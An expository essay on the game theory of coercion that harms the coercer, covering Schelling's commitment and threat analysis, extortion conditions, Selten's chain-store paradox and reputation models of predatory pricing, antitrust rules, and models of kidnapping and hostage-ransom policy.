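# Coercion that harms the coercer: when such strategies are stable and when a rational opponent can defeat them

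## What it means for a strategy to harm itself, and to be defeated

Coercion means getting someone to act by making refusal worse for them than it would otherwise be. Often it harms the coercer too. A large firm sells below cost until a newcomer leaves the market. A kidnapper kills a hostage and so loses the only thing he could exchange for a ransom. A government threatens to answer a border raid with a war that neither country would survive. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can be used to study why anyone who prefers more to less would use such a strategy, and what a rational opponent can do about it.

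Both questions are vaguer than they look, because a strategy can harm its user in at least four ways:

- The user takes a loss now to earn more later. A firm that fights one entrant at a loss may be buying a reputation that keeps the next ten away.
- The user makes a threat that costs nothing if it works and a good deal if it fails. Ransom demands and nuclear deterrence are of this type.
- The user accepts a loss because a rival loses more.
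- Everyone follows a rule that is bad for everyone, and everyone punishes those who break it, so that nobody can afford to stop alone.

A price war is an investment that can turn out well or badly. A threat is more like a bet that the other side will be sensible enough to give in. Accepting a loss to cause a rival a larger one differs from both, and whether it counts as self-harm depends on whether one measures the coercer's own payoff or its payoff relative to the rival's.

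### Payoffs, equilibria and a small threat game

In game theory, a payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, by that player's own preferences. Somebody who gladly burns $100 to cost a rival $200 has lost money but has not lowered their own payoff. Schelling (1960) similarly uses "winning" in *The Strategy of Conflict* to mean gaining by one's own values rather than beating the adversary. Payoffs also have no natural unit or zero point, so doubling all of one player's payoffs, or adding 7 to each, leaves that player's preferences unchanged. One can therefore compare two differences in the same player's payoffs, but comparing one player's loss with another's takes an extra assumption.

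A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy here is a rule for what to do in every situation that could arise. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces the idea to von Neumann, who showed in 1928 how to reduce a game with many moves to one in which the players choose whole strategies at the same time, and to Nash, who proposed equilibrium in 1951 as the general solution for games. The reduction is convenient, but it hides whether a threatener would really carry out the threat, which is what matters most about threats.

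The problem appears in a small game where a threatener demands something from a target. If the target complies, its payoff falls by 4 and the threatener's rises by 4. If the target refuses, the threatener can drop the matter or carry out the threat.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, or the threatener drops it after a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| The target complies | 4 | −4 |
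| The target refuses and the threatener does the damage | −2 | −10 |

In the first case, neither side can bind itself, and the threat is empty. If the target refuses, the threatener gets −2 by carrying out the threat and 0 by dropping it, so it drops it. The target foresees this and refuses, since refusing leaves it with 0 and complying with −4. Both end at 0.

Yet the game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the threatener's policy is to punish any refusal and the target's policy is to comply. The target prefers the −4 it gets by complying to the −10 it would get by refusing. The threatener collects 4 and never has to punish, so it gains nothing by changing its policy. But this equilibrium depends on a punishment that the threatener would not carry out if the target refused. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium that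 remains one after every possible history, including histories that the players never reach. In this game, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which both players get zero.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as possible. The target's is −4, because it can always pay instead of taking −10. The threatener's is 0, because it can always walk away. No Nash equilibrium gives a player less than its minmax payoff on average, so an outcome of −10 for the target requires a mistake or conflicting commitments by the two sides. Minmax payoffs matter even more when players interact repeatedly, because results known as folk theorems show that patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs above these levels, including very bad ones.

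### Schelling on commitment

A player can make the threat credible through commitment, which is a visible and binding choice, made before the other player moves, of how to act later. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) centred the theory on the paradox that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself, and that weakness in bargaining is often strength. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him as a graduate student, from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

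Schelling's standard example is a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he will not pay it. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling points out that the seller can get around this by finding the third party and offering a small sum to cancel the bet. A contract is therefore a weaker commitment when the people who could release the buyer from it are easier to reach.

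An ordinary commitment of this kind amounts to moving first. A threat is more complicated, and Schelling defines it as a commitment to a strategy for the second move. The threatener declares that if a certain event occurs, he will do something he would clearly prefer not to do. If he would want to do it anyway, as a householder would want to call the police on a trespasser, Schelling calls it a "warning". A warning only conveys true information, and both sides may welcome it.

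Suppose the threatener in the small game can commit first by posting a bond that it loses if it lets a refusal go unpunished. Punishing lowers its payoff by 2, so any bond larger than 2 makes punishing a refusal better than letting it go. The target now gets −4 if it pays and −10 if it refuses, so it pays. The threatener earns 4, and the damage never happens. Threats are attractive because punishment has to be carried out less often when it is more certain to follow a refusal.

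Suppose the target commits first instead, by posting a bond that it loses if it ever pays. This bond has to be larger than the threatener's. It must exceed 6, the difference between the target's payoff from paying (−4) and its payoff if the threat is carried out (−10). Once the target has posted such a bond, a threat can only bring the threatener −2, so it makes none and both stay at 0. If the only available bonds are of size 3, 4 or 5, the threatener can use them but the target cannot. Schelling analyzes a game of his own with this feature, in which medium-sized penalties help only one player, and that player wins.

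If both sides commit without seeing the other's commitment, they get −2 and −10. Schelling imagines bargainers who post binding letters that cross in the mail. For the same reason, a target has to show its stubbornness early. Refusing to believe a threat, or being impossible to reach, helps only before the threatener has bound itself. Theorists still dispute who gets to commit first when each side can foresee the other's reasoning, a question that also arises in the prisoner's dilemma with a mutually destructive option.

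Real commitments are seldom as clear-cut as a bond. Union leaders stir up their members before wage talks so that the leaders cannot accept a low offer even if they want to. An injured driver hands the claim to an insurance company, which has to sue to protect its reputation in later cases. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) describes four techniques: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, making the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational. He concludes that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and that successful blackmail is an art.

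### How often a threat has to work

Since nobody can be sure how a target will respond, the threatener needs to know how much failure it can afford. Let g be its gain from compliance, c the cost of carrying out the threat, and p the probability that the target complies. A threatener that always carries out its threats expects

p × g − (1 − p) × c,

which is positive only when p is greater than c/(g + c). In the small game that is 2/(4 + 2), or one third. Targets who pay less than a third of the time make the threat a losing business. They do not have to refuse every time.

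Refusers can still lose, however. Once a committed threat has arrived, a target who pays loses 4 and one who refuses loses 10. If no threat arrives, the two policies give the same result, so the only benefit of being a refuser is that it deters threats. If a known payer attracts ten threats, he loses 40. A known refuser loses 10 for each threat he attracts, so refusing is the better policy only if he attracts fewer than four. Whether he does depends on how well threateners can tell refusers from payers, which is an empirical question.

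The threatener can also improve its odds by threatening less. Schelling considers a driver whose passenger pulls a gun. The driver cannot plausibly promise to kill them both, but he can press the accelerator and create some risk of it until the passenger throws the gun out of the window. In the small game, if the threatener carries out its threat with a probability just above 40 per cent, refusal is still slightly worse for the target than paying (an expected loss of a little over 4). The threatener's expected loss from a refusal falls from 2 to about 0.8, and the break-even compliance rate falls from one third to about one sixth. Schelling's general rule is to use the smallest threat that still works, because threats sometimes fail and are sometimes carried out by accident. However, a threat this close to the minimum fails if the target slightly underestimates the risk.

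### Four senses of defeat

"Can a rational opponent defeat this strategy?" has at least four readings. The opponent might

- earn more than the coercer,
- make coercion unprofitable, so that the coercer would have done better never to start,
- displace the coercive strategy in a population over time, or
- leave a bad equilibrium together with everyone else in it.

These meanings of defeat differ even in the small game. If the payoffs are read as money, the target does not finish ahead of the threatener in any of the three outcomes, and at best ties at zero. An opponent who insists on finishing ahead will therefore conclude that extortion is unbeatable, but one who only wants to make it unprofitable can do so by committing first, and loses nothing. A target who refuses after the threatener has committed also makes the threat a net loss for the threatener, but few would call this a victory,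 because the target loses 10.

Whether one strategy displaces another depends on their average payoffs across many encounters. A strategy can lose or tie every encounter and still spread, provided that it does well with its own kind while coercers badly harm one another. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot displace it once it is common. A group can also abandon a strategy together. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but several players may gain by changing at once. When a whole group enforces a harmful rule on itself, its members may therefore be unable to escape the rule individually but able to end it by agreement.

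### Telling a threat from an offer

Much advice to targets amounts to "refuse threats, accept offers", which assumes that targets can tell the two apart. The payoffs of the deal alone are not enough to do so. In the small game, moving from the row in which the damage happens to compliance raises the threatener's payoff from −2 to 4 and the target's from −10 to −4. Each gains 6, so measured from that row, the ransom looks like the price in a sale that benefits both sides equally.

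The row of zeros makes it extortion. Tobias Baumann, who writes on how conflict between agents could cause large-scale suffering, argues in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that extortion and bargaining share a payoff structure but differ in their relation to a "default" outcome. Trade makes both parties better off than the default. In extortion, one party threatens to push the other below the default unless it gets something. Retaliation also lowers both payoffs, but only in response to an uncooperative act. *Extortion and trade negotiations* gives similar conditions in terms of rankings. Surrender must be the extorter's best outcome and must leave the victim worse off than the default, and carrying out the threat must be worse than the default for both. If carrying it out would not be worse for the victim than the default, it is a mere threat. Such threats are common in ordinary haggling,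 where each side keeps hinting that it will walk away.

Whether a demand counts as extortion therefore depends on the default, which nobody has defined satisfactorily. Baumann suggests using what a player would have done if simply maximising its own utility, but gives an example that is hard to fit to this definition. Some laws punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would by default walk past, so for him the law is technically extortion, yet most people think it legitimate. Baumann's explanation is that people approve of a coercive mechanism when its existence is good for the average member of society, and condemn it otherwise. That seems right as an account of how people use words like "extortion", but it is less helpful to a target who has to classify a demand on the spot. A threatener also has good reason to make the classification harder, for instance by making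 a habit of doing harm and then demanding concessions in return for stopping.

In the philosophy of language, Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that the point of a threat is to change the conditions under which the other person decides, by putting them into a new, smaller game. This fits the committed threatener well, but a binding offer changes the conditions of decision too. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) describe how a player or an outsider can extract profit without any punishment, by committing to pay rewards that depend on the outcome. They call this non-coercive extortion. A player who refuses threats and accepts every offer would still be vulnerable to it.

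### When extortion pays

Baumann, in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, proposes three conditions for extortion to work well. His example has Alice and Bob, who own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. The conditions are ratios:

- The threatener's possible gain, divided by the cost of carrying out the threat, should be above 1. For Alice it is 1,000/500, or 2.
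- The target's loss from giving in, divided by the further loss from refusing, should be below 1. For Bob it is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- The harm to the target, divided by the cost to the threatener, should be above 1. Here it is 10,000/500, or 20.

The small game passes as well, with 2, two thirds and 5.

The thresholds are rules of thumb, and two of them can be read as probabilities. If r is the first ratio, the break-even compliance rate c/(g + c) equals 1/(1 + r), so a ratio above 1 means that the threatener gains on average even if only half the targets give in. A second ratio below 1 means that a target should pay if it thinks there is a one-half chance that the threatener will act. In the small game, the target should pay if it thinks this chance is above 4/10. If the threatener is certain to act, the target should pay as long as the demand is smaller than the harm, so extortion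 can succeed even when the second ratio is far above 1.

Defences work by changing the ratios. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of Bob's, and assumes he is certain to press it if Alice presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs Alice $2,500. Her first ratio drops from 2 to 0.4, and the compliance rate she needs rises from one third to five sevenths. Bob's counterthreat must also be credible, and it makes the worst outcome worse for both of them.

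The condition on relative harm is the weak one. The threatener compares its own gain with its own cost, and the target compares its loss from paying with its loss from refusing, so neither calculation includes relative harm. The condition also breaks the rule about units. Multiplying all of the target's payoffs by ten changes nothing about what the target wants, but it raises the third ratio in the small game from 5 to 50 and leaves the other two unchanged. Baumann partly concedes this. He thinks Alice's threat would lack credibility if her button also destroyed all of her own money, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to such a threat.

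A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling argued this against Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, whose 1957 textbook assumed that a threat must hurt the target more. A driver can succeed by threatening to smash an old car with a new one. So can a man at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and Schelling adds that he does better if his eyes are bloodshot. Slantchev (2014) illustrates the point in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* with a stylised missile crisis in which the United States imposes a blockade. If the Soviet Union runs it, the United States would lose 10 by going to war and 15 by backing down, so it would fight. The Soviet Union would lose 5 in a war but only 2 by respecting the blockade, so it respects it. The American loss of 10 plays no part in the Soviet decision. Strictly,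 this is a warning in Schelling's sense, because the United States would want to fight if the blockade were run, but the target makes the same comparison when a threat is backed by a firm commitment.

The harm a threatener would suffer by carrying out its threat does matter in two ways. It determines how strong a commitment the threatener needs, and it enters the break-even formula once there is a chance that the target will refuse anyway. Schelling grants that the possibility of error moves the theory some way back towards the older view. It does not move it all the way, because the harm has to be small relative to the threatener's own prize. A threatener who stands to gain 100 can gain on average by threatening something that would set it back 20 and the target 11, as long as giving in would set the target back less than 11 and more than one target in six gives in.

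## An incumbent firm that fights entrants at a loss

Once a newcomer has opened for business, a price war costs the established firm money and may not even drive the newcomer out. The usual explanation is that the firm fights to build a reputation with other firms that are watching. Many economists thought this implausible. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, list the standard objections to predation, which here means selling at a loss to expel or deter a rival. It is expensive, a rival who knows that the low prices are temporary can wait them out, and raising prices afterwards attracts new entrants. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten built a game in which other firms are watching, and showed that by strict logic this does not make fighting worthwhile.

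### Twenty towns

A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market or fight with ruinously low prices.

| What happens in a town | Chain | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| The competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
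| The competitor enters and the chain shares | 2 | 2 |
| The competitor enters and the chain fights | 0 | 0 |

In town 20 the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the competitor enters. In town 19 fighting would be worthwhile only if it kept the last competitor out, but that competitor will enter regardless, so the chain shares there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters, the chain never fights, and it earns 2 in each town, or 40 in total, compared with 100 if every competitor stayed out.

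The obvious alternative is to fight anyone who enters the first 17 towns and share only in the last three. If this deters all 17 competitors, the chain earns 91. Each fight costs it 2 compared with sharing, and each competitor who stays out gains it 3, so it breaks even if it deters two competitors for every three it fights, which is the 40 per cent given by the break-even formula. Even if ten of the 17 enter and it fights them all, it earns 41, slightly more than it would from sharing in every town.

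*A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox* (Kaneko and Ishikawa, 2023) quotes Selten as writing that he would follow this policy himself if he had to play the chain's part. In his experience, mathematically trained people saw that the induction was valid but would "refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior". To explain this, he supposed that people decide by routine, by imagining what might happen, or by careful reasoning, and that routine determines which result they act on, so someone can understand the induction and still fight.

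That may be true of people, but Milgrom and Roberts point out that the induction requires a competitor who has watched the chain fight every earlier entrant to remain absolutely certain that it will share the market next time. Few business owners who had seen those fights would be certain enough to risk their savings by entering.

### One chance in a thousand

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) assume that competitors are slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. It is probably an ordinary chain with the payoffs above, but it might be a tough one that gains from fighting and so always fights. Suppose competitors initially put the chance of a tough chain at 1 in 1,000. A competitor gets 1 if it stays out, 2 if it enters and the chain doesn't fight, and 0 if it enters and the chain fights, so it stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is at least one half.

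The solution again starts from the end. Let p be the probability that the chain is tough, as competitors see it at the time.

- With one town left, only a tough chain fights, so the competitor stays out if p is at least 1/2.
- With two towns left and p below 1/2, an ordinary chain fights some of the time. If it always fought, a fight would tell the last competitor nothing, and if it never did, a single fight would prove it tough and it would want to fight after all. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that p rises to exactly 1/2 after a fight. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the overall chance of a fight must then be p divided by 1/2, or 2p. The competitor stays out if 2p is at least 1/2, which means that p is at least 1/4.
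- With three towns left, a fight has to raise p to 1/4, so its chance is 4p and the competitor stays out if p is at least 1/8.

The threshold halves with each extra town. With ten towns left, it is (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024, which is just below 1/1,000, so the competitor stays out. If it entered, the chance of a fight would be 512 in 1,000. With eleven or more towns left, even an ordinary chain would certainly fight. With nine left, the chance of a fight is only 256 in 1,000, so the competitor enters.

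In the 20-town game, the first eleven competitors stay out, and the chain earns 5 from each town without fighting. In the last nine towns, an ordinary chain does no better on average than if it shared every time. Its expected total is therefore 55 + 18 = 73, compared with 40 if competitors had no doubt that it was ordinary. The chain is willing to risk a fight late in the game because the next competitor, who is then indifferent between entering and staying out, stays out with probability two thirds. The chain earns 3 more when a competitor stays out than when it shares, so its expected gain is 2, the same amount it gave up by fighting.

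The result depends on the chain caring enough about the future. An ordinary chain gives in to the first entrant if its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next town relative to the present one, is below 0.4.

Milgrom and Roberts get a similar result without a chain that enjoys fighting. In their main model, the firm always earns less in a market by fighting an entrant than by sharing, but competitors think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting every time. They calculate the maximum number of entrants that a firm that always fights could face, however many markets it has. If competitors can earn at least three quarters as much elsewhere as they would by sharing the market, the maximum is 4 when they initially put the chance that the firm follows the rule at one in a thousand, 9 at one in a million and 14 at one in a billion.

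The threat of a fight may deter competitors even if they have no doubt about what the firm is like. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, two competitors both know that the firm is not a predator, but the firm does not know that the second one knows. It would fight the first in the hope of deterring the second, and the first stays out because it understands this. The induction works only if everyone knows the payoffs, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end, which is never true in real markets.

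The weak point of this explanation is that the modeller has to choose what competitors are unsure about. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a clever choice could produce almost any behaviour in such a game, and they concede that game theory doesn't help with the choice. If competitors are instead unsure whether the chain has bound itself to fight, and can misread the commitment, the deterrent effect can vanish and Selten's result returns. The outcome also depends on how competitors interpret a fight. Kreps and Wilson construct a two-town equilibrium in which competitors take fighting as a sign of weakness, so even a tough chain shares the market in the first town. They reject this equilibrium as not very sensible, which seems fair, but they need an extra assumption about beliefs to rule it out. Rosenthal had earlier proposed treating each player as a decision-maker who assigns probabilities to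 what the others will do. This also makes fighting reasonable, but it assumes the competitors' reactions instead of deriving them.

### What a patient incumbent can guarantee itself

If the number of towns is infinite, the chain can deter entry even when everyone knows its payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts show that it is an equilibrium for a sufficiently patient chain to fight every entrant and for everyone to stay out. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to enter and the chain to share the market forever, and countless other equilibria lie in between. A small doubt about the chain removes most of these equilibria.

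Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved this for a large class of games in which one long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once. The long-lived player's Stackelberg payoff is what it would earn by publicly committing to the best single action and having opponents respond to that commitment. For the chain, committing to fight earns 5 per town and committing to share earns 2, so the Stackelberg payoff is 5. If opponents give any positive probability to a type that always takes the best action to commit to, then the long-lived player's payoff in every Nash equilibrium has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the player's discount factor approaches one. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* explains that opponents who keep seeing the same action eventually expect it.

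In the chain-store example, a competitor enters only if it puts the chance of a fight at one half or less, so every fight at least doubles the probability that the chain is tough. Nine doublings take that probability from 1 in 1,000 to above one half, after which nobody enters. A chain that always fights therefore has to fight in at most nine towns, however many there are. In the worst case these are the first nine, and the chain is guaranteed an average payoff per town, with later towns discounted, of 5 times the ninth power of its discount factor. This is about 4.6 at a discount factor of 0.99. At 0.9 it is about 1.9, less than the 2 the chain could have had by sharing, so the guarantee is worth little to a firm that is only moderately patient.

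Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs adjusting when the players do not move at the same time, because an opponent's choice can prevent anyone from seeing what the long-lived player would have done. This does not hurt the chain here, because it earns its full 5 in a town where nobody enters, even though competitors learn nothing from that town.

The assumption that each opponent plays only once matters more. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* studies opponents who return, with discounting, and derives a guarantee that is generally lower than Levine and Fudenberg's. A returning opponent may accept a fight today because of how it affects later rounds. Competitors also need good records of past play. In some related games, they see only the long-lived player's last few actions and what earlier opponents did. Even a very patient player can then be stuck in an equilibrium that is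 no better for it than the worst equilibrium of a single encounter.

### Evidence from the laboratory and from price wars

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had people play the game for money. One monopolist met a series of different entrants over eight periods. A "weak" monopolist earned more in any single period by giving in to an entrant, while a "strong" one earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought all entrants in the early periods, as the reputation models predict. But they also did so when the experimenters included no strong monopolists, and several other predictions of those models failed.

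Fighting without strong types contradicts the backward induction, but we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Participants may have already suspected that some people like to fight, which is all that Kreps and Wilson need. Or they may not have reasoned back through eight periods, which is closer to Selten's explanation. Bruttel and Glöckner object that we can learn little about real markets, where a firm can set many prices, from a design with so few choices. They also cite a classroom experiment with several markets in which the evidence was mixed and incumbents only sometimes reached a monopoly.

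Milgrom and Roberts mention government inquiries in the United States and Britain early in the twentieth century that found many cases of predatory pricing against new shipping lines through "fighting ships", vessels put on a route to undercut a newcomer. They admit that it is hard to know whether the established lines cut prices to deter later entrants. Still, a firm thinking of entering an industry with a century of such episodes would probably take them into account.

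Sugar offers firmer evidence that a dominant firm did sell at a loss. The American Sugar Refining Company, which grew out of the Sugar Trust, at times charged less than marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Its margins also fell below a lower bound on what competition would have produced, so ordinary rivalry cannot explain them. The company priced this way only when the relative cost to itself was small. The clearest gain, which Selten's game leaves out, was that entrants and small refiners became cheaper to buy. The price wars strengthened the company's reputation as a willing predator, and may also have discouraged rivals from adding capacity and raised its share of the industry's profits. Their effect on later entry, which is the subject of the reputation models, is less certain.

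The same price war can fit more than one theory. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's coffee to the eastern United States, fierce price wars broke out with Maxwell House, the established brand there. Milgrom and Roberts think these price wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision to stay out of New York City. The legal and economic study *Predatory Pricing* uses the coffee market to illustrate a different strategy, one that does not require the incumbent to have a reputation for toughness. The incumbent disrupts a newcomer's trial run so that the newcomer cannot tell how profitable the market would be.

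### How entrants can reply

The chain's reputation is only useful against competitors who have yet to decide whether to enter, so if all 20 enter on the same day, an ordinary chain has no reason to fight any of them. A smaller group can also be enough. Suppose k competitors enter together and the rest decide later. Fighting the whole group costs the chain 2k, and the most it can gain by deterring the rest is 3 × (20 − k). At k = 12 both equal 24, so the chain cannot profit from fighting a group of twelve even if it deters everyone else. The competitors have to trust each other, though, because one who enters expecting eleven others and finds only three gets 0 instead of 1.

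One large rival could enter every town by itself, but it would have to enter them all at once. Kreps and Wilson find that replacing the separate competitors with a single one that considers the towns one by one does not change the outcome, as long as the chain knows that rival's payoffs.

A competitor can also sign long contracts with customers before it opens, at a price between its own costs and the monopoly price. If the contracts guarantee it more than 1 even during a price war, it should enter whatever the chain does, and the chain's only reason to fight it would be to deter other entrants. However, a customer who expects a price war may wait for the low prices and let other customers sign, and the chain can offer long contracts of its own.

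To outlast the chain, a rival needs a reputation of its own. Kreps and Wilson analyse a single rival that may be tough, meaning that it gains from entering even if the chain fights. An ordinary firm on either side keeps fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give in first. At every moment there is a small chance that an ordinary firm gives in, and eventually one always does.

Which side has the advantage depends on their reputations and on what each stands to gain relative to the cost of fighting. In Selten's game, the chain risks 2 in each town to win 3, and the rival risks 1 to win 1. With these numbers in the continuous-time version of Kreps and Wilson's model, the two sides are evenly matched when the probability that the rival is tough equals the probability that the chain is tough raised to the power 2/3. If the chain's probability of being tough is 1 in 1,000, the rival's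 must therefore be 1 in 100 to match it. If the rival's is also only 1 in 1,000, an ordinary rival gives up at the outset about nine times in ten. A competitor that will enter only one market has little reason to take losses to build a reputation, so this reply mostly suits large firms that will meet the incumbent repeatedly.

Governments can instead change the payoffs by subsidizing entrants. Li and Pei (2021) show that a small subsidy makes an incumbent that is building a reputation fight harder, while a large one removes its reason to fight. In the chain-store game, a subsidy of 0.5 for entering means that competitors stay out only if the chance of a fight is at least three quarters. The reputation needed to deter entry then shrinks by a quarter with each extra town instead of halving, so a 1-in-1,000 reputation deters entry only while 25 or more towns remain. In a 20-town game, the first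 competitor therefore enters, and the chain sometimes fights when it would not have had to without the subsidy. With a subsidy above 1, entering pays even when the chain fights, so a price war cannot keep anyone out.

Courts have mostly judged predation by comparing prices with costs. Under the Areeda-Turner rule, a price is suspect if it is below marginal cost, or below average variable cost where marginal cost is hard to measure. Comanor and Frech trace the rule to a belief that firms rarely attempt predation, rarely succeed, and are hard to catch when they do. They would keep the cost comparison but no longer let it decide cases. Milgrom and Roberts also warn courts against dismissing predation as irrational when a firm operates in several similar markets. If a firm's reputation deters entrants, there will be few price wars to investigate, so their rarity is poor evidence that the threat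 is harmless.

A cost test also misses an incumbent efficient enough to ruin a newcomer while covering its own costs. Edlin, Roux and colleagues (2019) studied this case in *Hunting Unicorns*, using experiments with one incumbent and one potential entrant. With no rule, the threat of price cuts after entry kept entrants out and let incumbents charge monopoly prices. The current American rule, from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, did not help. It requires proof that the price was below cost and that the firm was likely to recover its losses later.

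Two other rules did change behaviour. William Baumol's proposal, which stops an incumbent from raising its price again after the entrant leaves, lowered prices after exit. Aaron Edlin's own proposal restricts price cuts for a time after entry. Under it, incumbents charged less before entry, since they could no longer wait for an entrant before cutting prices, and more entrants came in. But under both rules, competition after entry was weaker than with no rule.

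## Kidnapping and ransomware: does refusing to pay work?

A government that refuses to ransom its citizens is in much the same position as the chain store, because it accepts a terrible loss in one case in the hope that later kidnappers will leave its people alone. "Never pay" is the most common advice to anyone facing coercion, and there are decades of kidnapping records to test it against. There is also a newer and much larger set of cases involving ransomware, software that locks a victim's data so that criminals can demand money for its return.

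### Why families pay

Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, modelled a kidnapper and a hostage's family. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate the game, which runs as follows:

1. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage, and if so demands a ransom D.
2. The family offers C, which can be anything from zero to D.
3. With probability a × (1 − C/D), the kidnapper kills the hostage because the offer is too low, even though this does him no good. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the chance of this if the family offers nothing.
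4. Otherwise he chooses between killing the hostage and taking C for a release.
5. The police catch him with probability q in either case. If they catch him after a release, the family gets its money back.

In step 4 the kidnapper always releases the hostage, because killing earns him nothing and, if the police catch him, brings a punishment at least as heavy as he would get for releasing the hostage. The ransom therefore depends entirely on step 3. If a were zero, the family could offer nothing and still get the hostage back.

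Let W be the family's loss if the hostage dies and X the kidnapper's loss if the police catch him after a release. Working backwards, the family pays in full any demand up to

a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q),

and offers less when the demand is higher. The kidnapper does best by demanding exactly this amount. He then expects aW/(1 + a) − qX, and he takes a hostage only if this is positive.

Suppose W is 100, X is 50, a is one quarter and q is one fifth. The kidnapper demands 25, the family pays, and he expects to gain 10. If he demanded 30, the family would offer only 17.5, and if he demanded more than about 42, it would offer nothing. The family does slightly better by paying the 25 than by refusing. Its expected loss if it pays is 20, because it has a one-in-five chance of recovering the money, compared with 25 if it refuses and takes a one-in-four chance of losing 100.

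The kidnapper has far more at stake in the family's decision. Suppose a kidnapper who kills the hostage loses 10 if he escapes and 100 if the police catch him. If he knew the family would offer nothing, he would expect to lose 14.5 from the kidnapping, so he would not attempt it. But before he takes the hostage, the family has to convince him that it will offer nothing, and few families can.

Better policing reduces the kidnapper's expected gain, even though it raises the ransom demand. If q doubles to two fifths, the demand rises from 25 to 33 because the family is more likely to get its money back and so is willing to pay more, but the kidnapper's expected gain falls to zero. Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture differ between kidnappers who kill their hostages and those who release them. They find that releasing the hostage may no longer be the kidnapper's best choice if the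 police are better at catching those who release.

### When a pledge to refuse breaks down

Governments can commit in advance more easily than families because they deal with many kidnappings and can announce a policy. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) analyzes when a government would want to bind itself not to negotiate. In the game, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how often an attempt to seize hostages fails. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they succeed, the government either concedes or refuses.

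The government makes its no-concessions pledge before it knows who the hostage will be. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, explain that if terrorists seize someone important enough, refusing is worse for the government than conceding, and the government regrets its pledge. They give two examples. The Reagan administration, publicly committed to making no concessions, traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986. Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974.

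Kidnappers can foresee this. Suppose a concession is worth 4 to a group and a failed operation costs it 2. By the break-even formula, the group must win concessions in more than a third of its attempts. Suppose also that the government would give in for half of the hostages the group might take. If half of the group's kidnapping attempts succeed, it wins a concession only a quarter of the time and should not try. If four fifths succeed, it wins 40 per cent of the time, and the pledge no longer deters it. The pledge can also fail if the group overestimates how often the government would give in.

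According to Sandler and Arce, a pledge to refuse concessions works only if terrorists believe it, nobody lacks relevant information, terrorists gain nothing except through concessions, and security is good enough that attempts to take hostages fail. A government that met the last condition would hardly need the pledge. The condition about gains fails whenever a group wants publicity or martyrs, because the group then benefits from kidnapping whatever the government's policy on ransoms. To make the pledge believable, a government would need a rule that punished it for breaking the pledge, such as a constitutional amendment, or enough concern for its reputation in later cases.

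### Who bears the cost of a ransom

A family has a strong reason to pay a ransom because it gets its relative back, while the kidnappings that the payment encourages mostly harm strangers. In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Todd Sandler described the exchange as "trading one for one" because each hostage recovered by concession leads to roughly one more abduction. By that estimate, a ransom saves nobody on balance.

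Insurance makes ransoms easier to pay. The model in *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* implies that if a policy makes kidnapping more likely, a family should insure itself only partly. In the model, insured families can also buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill. But a family choosing a policy considers the risk to itself and may ignore the risk to its neighbours.

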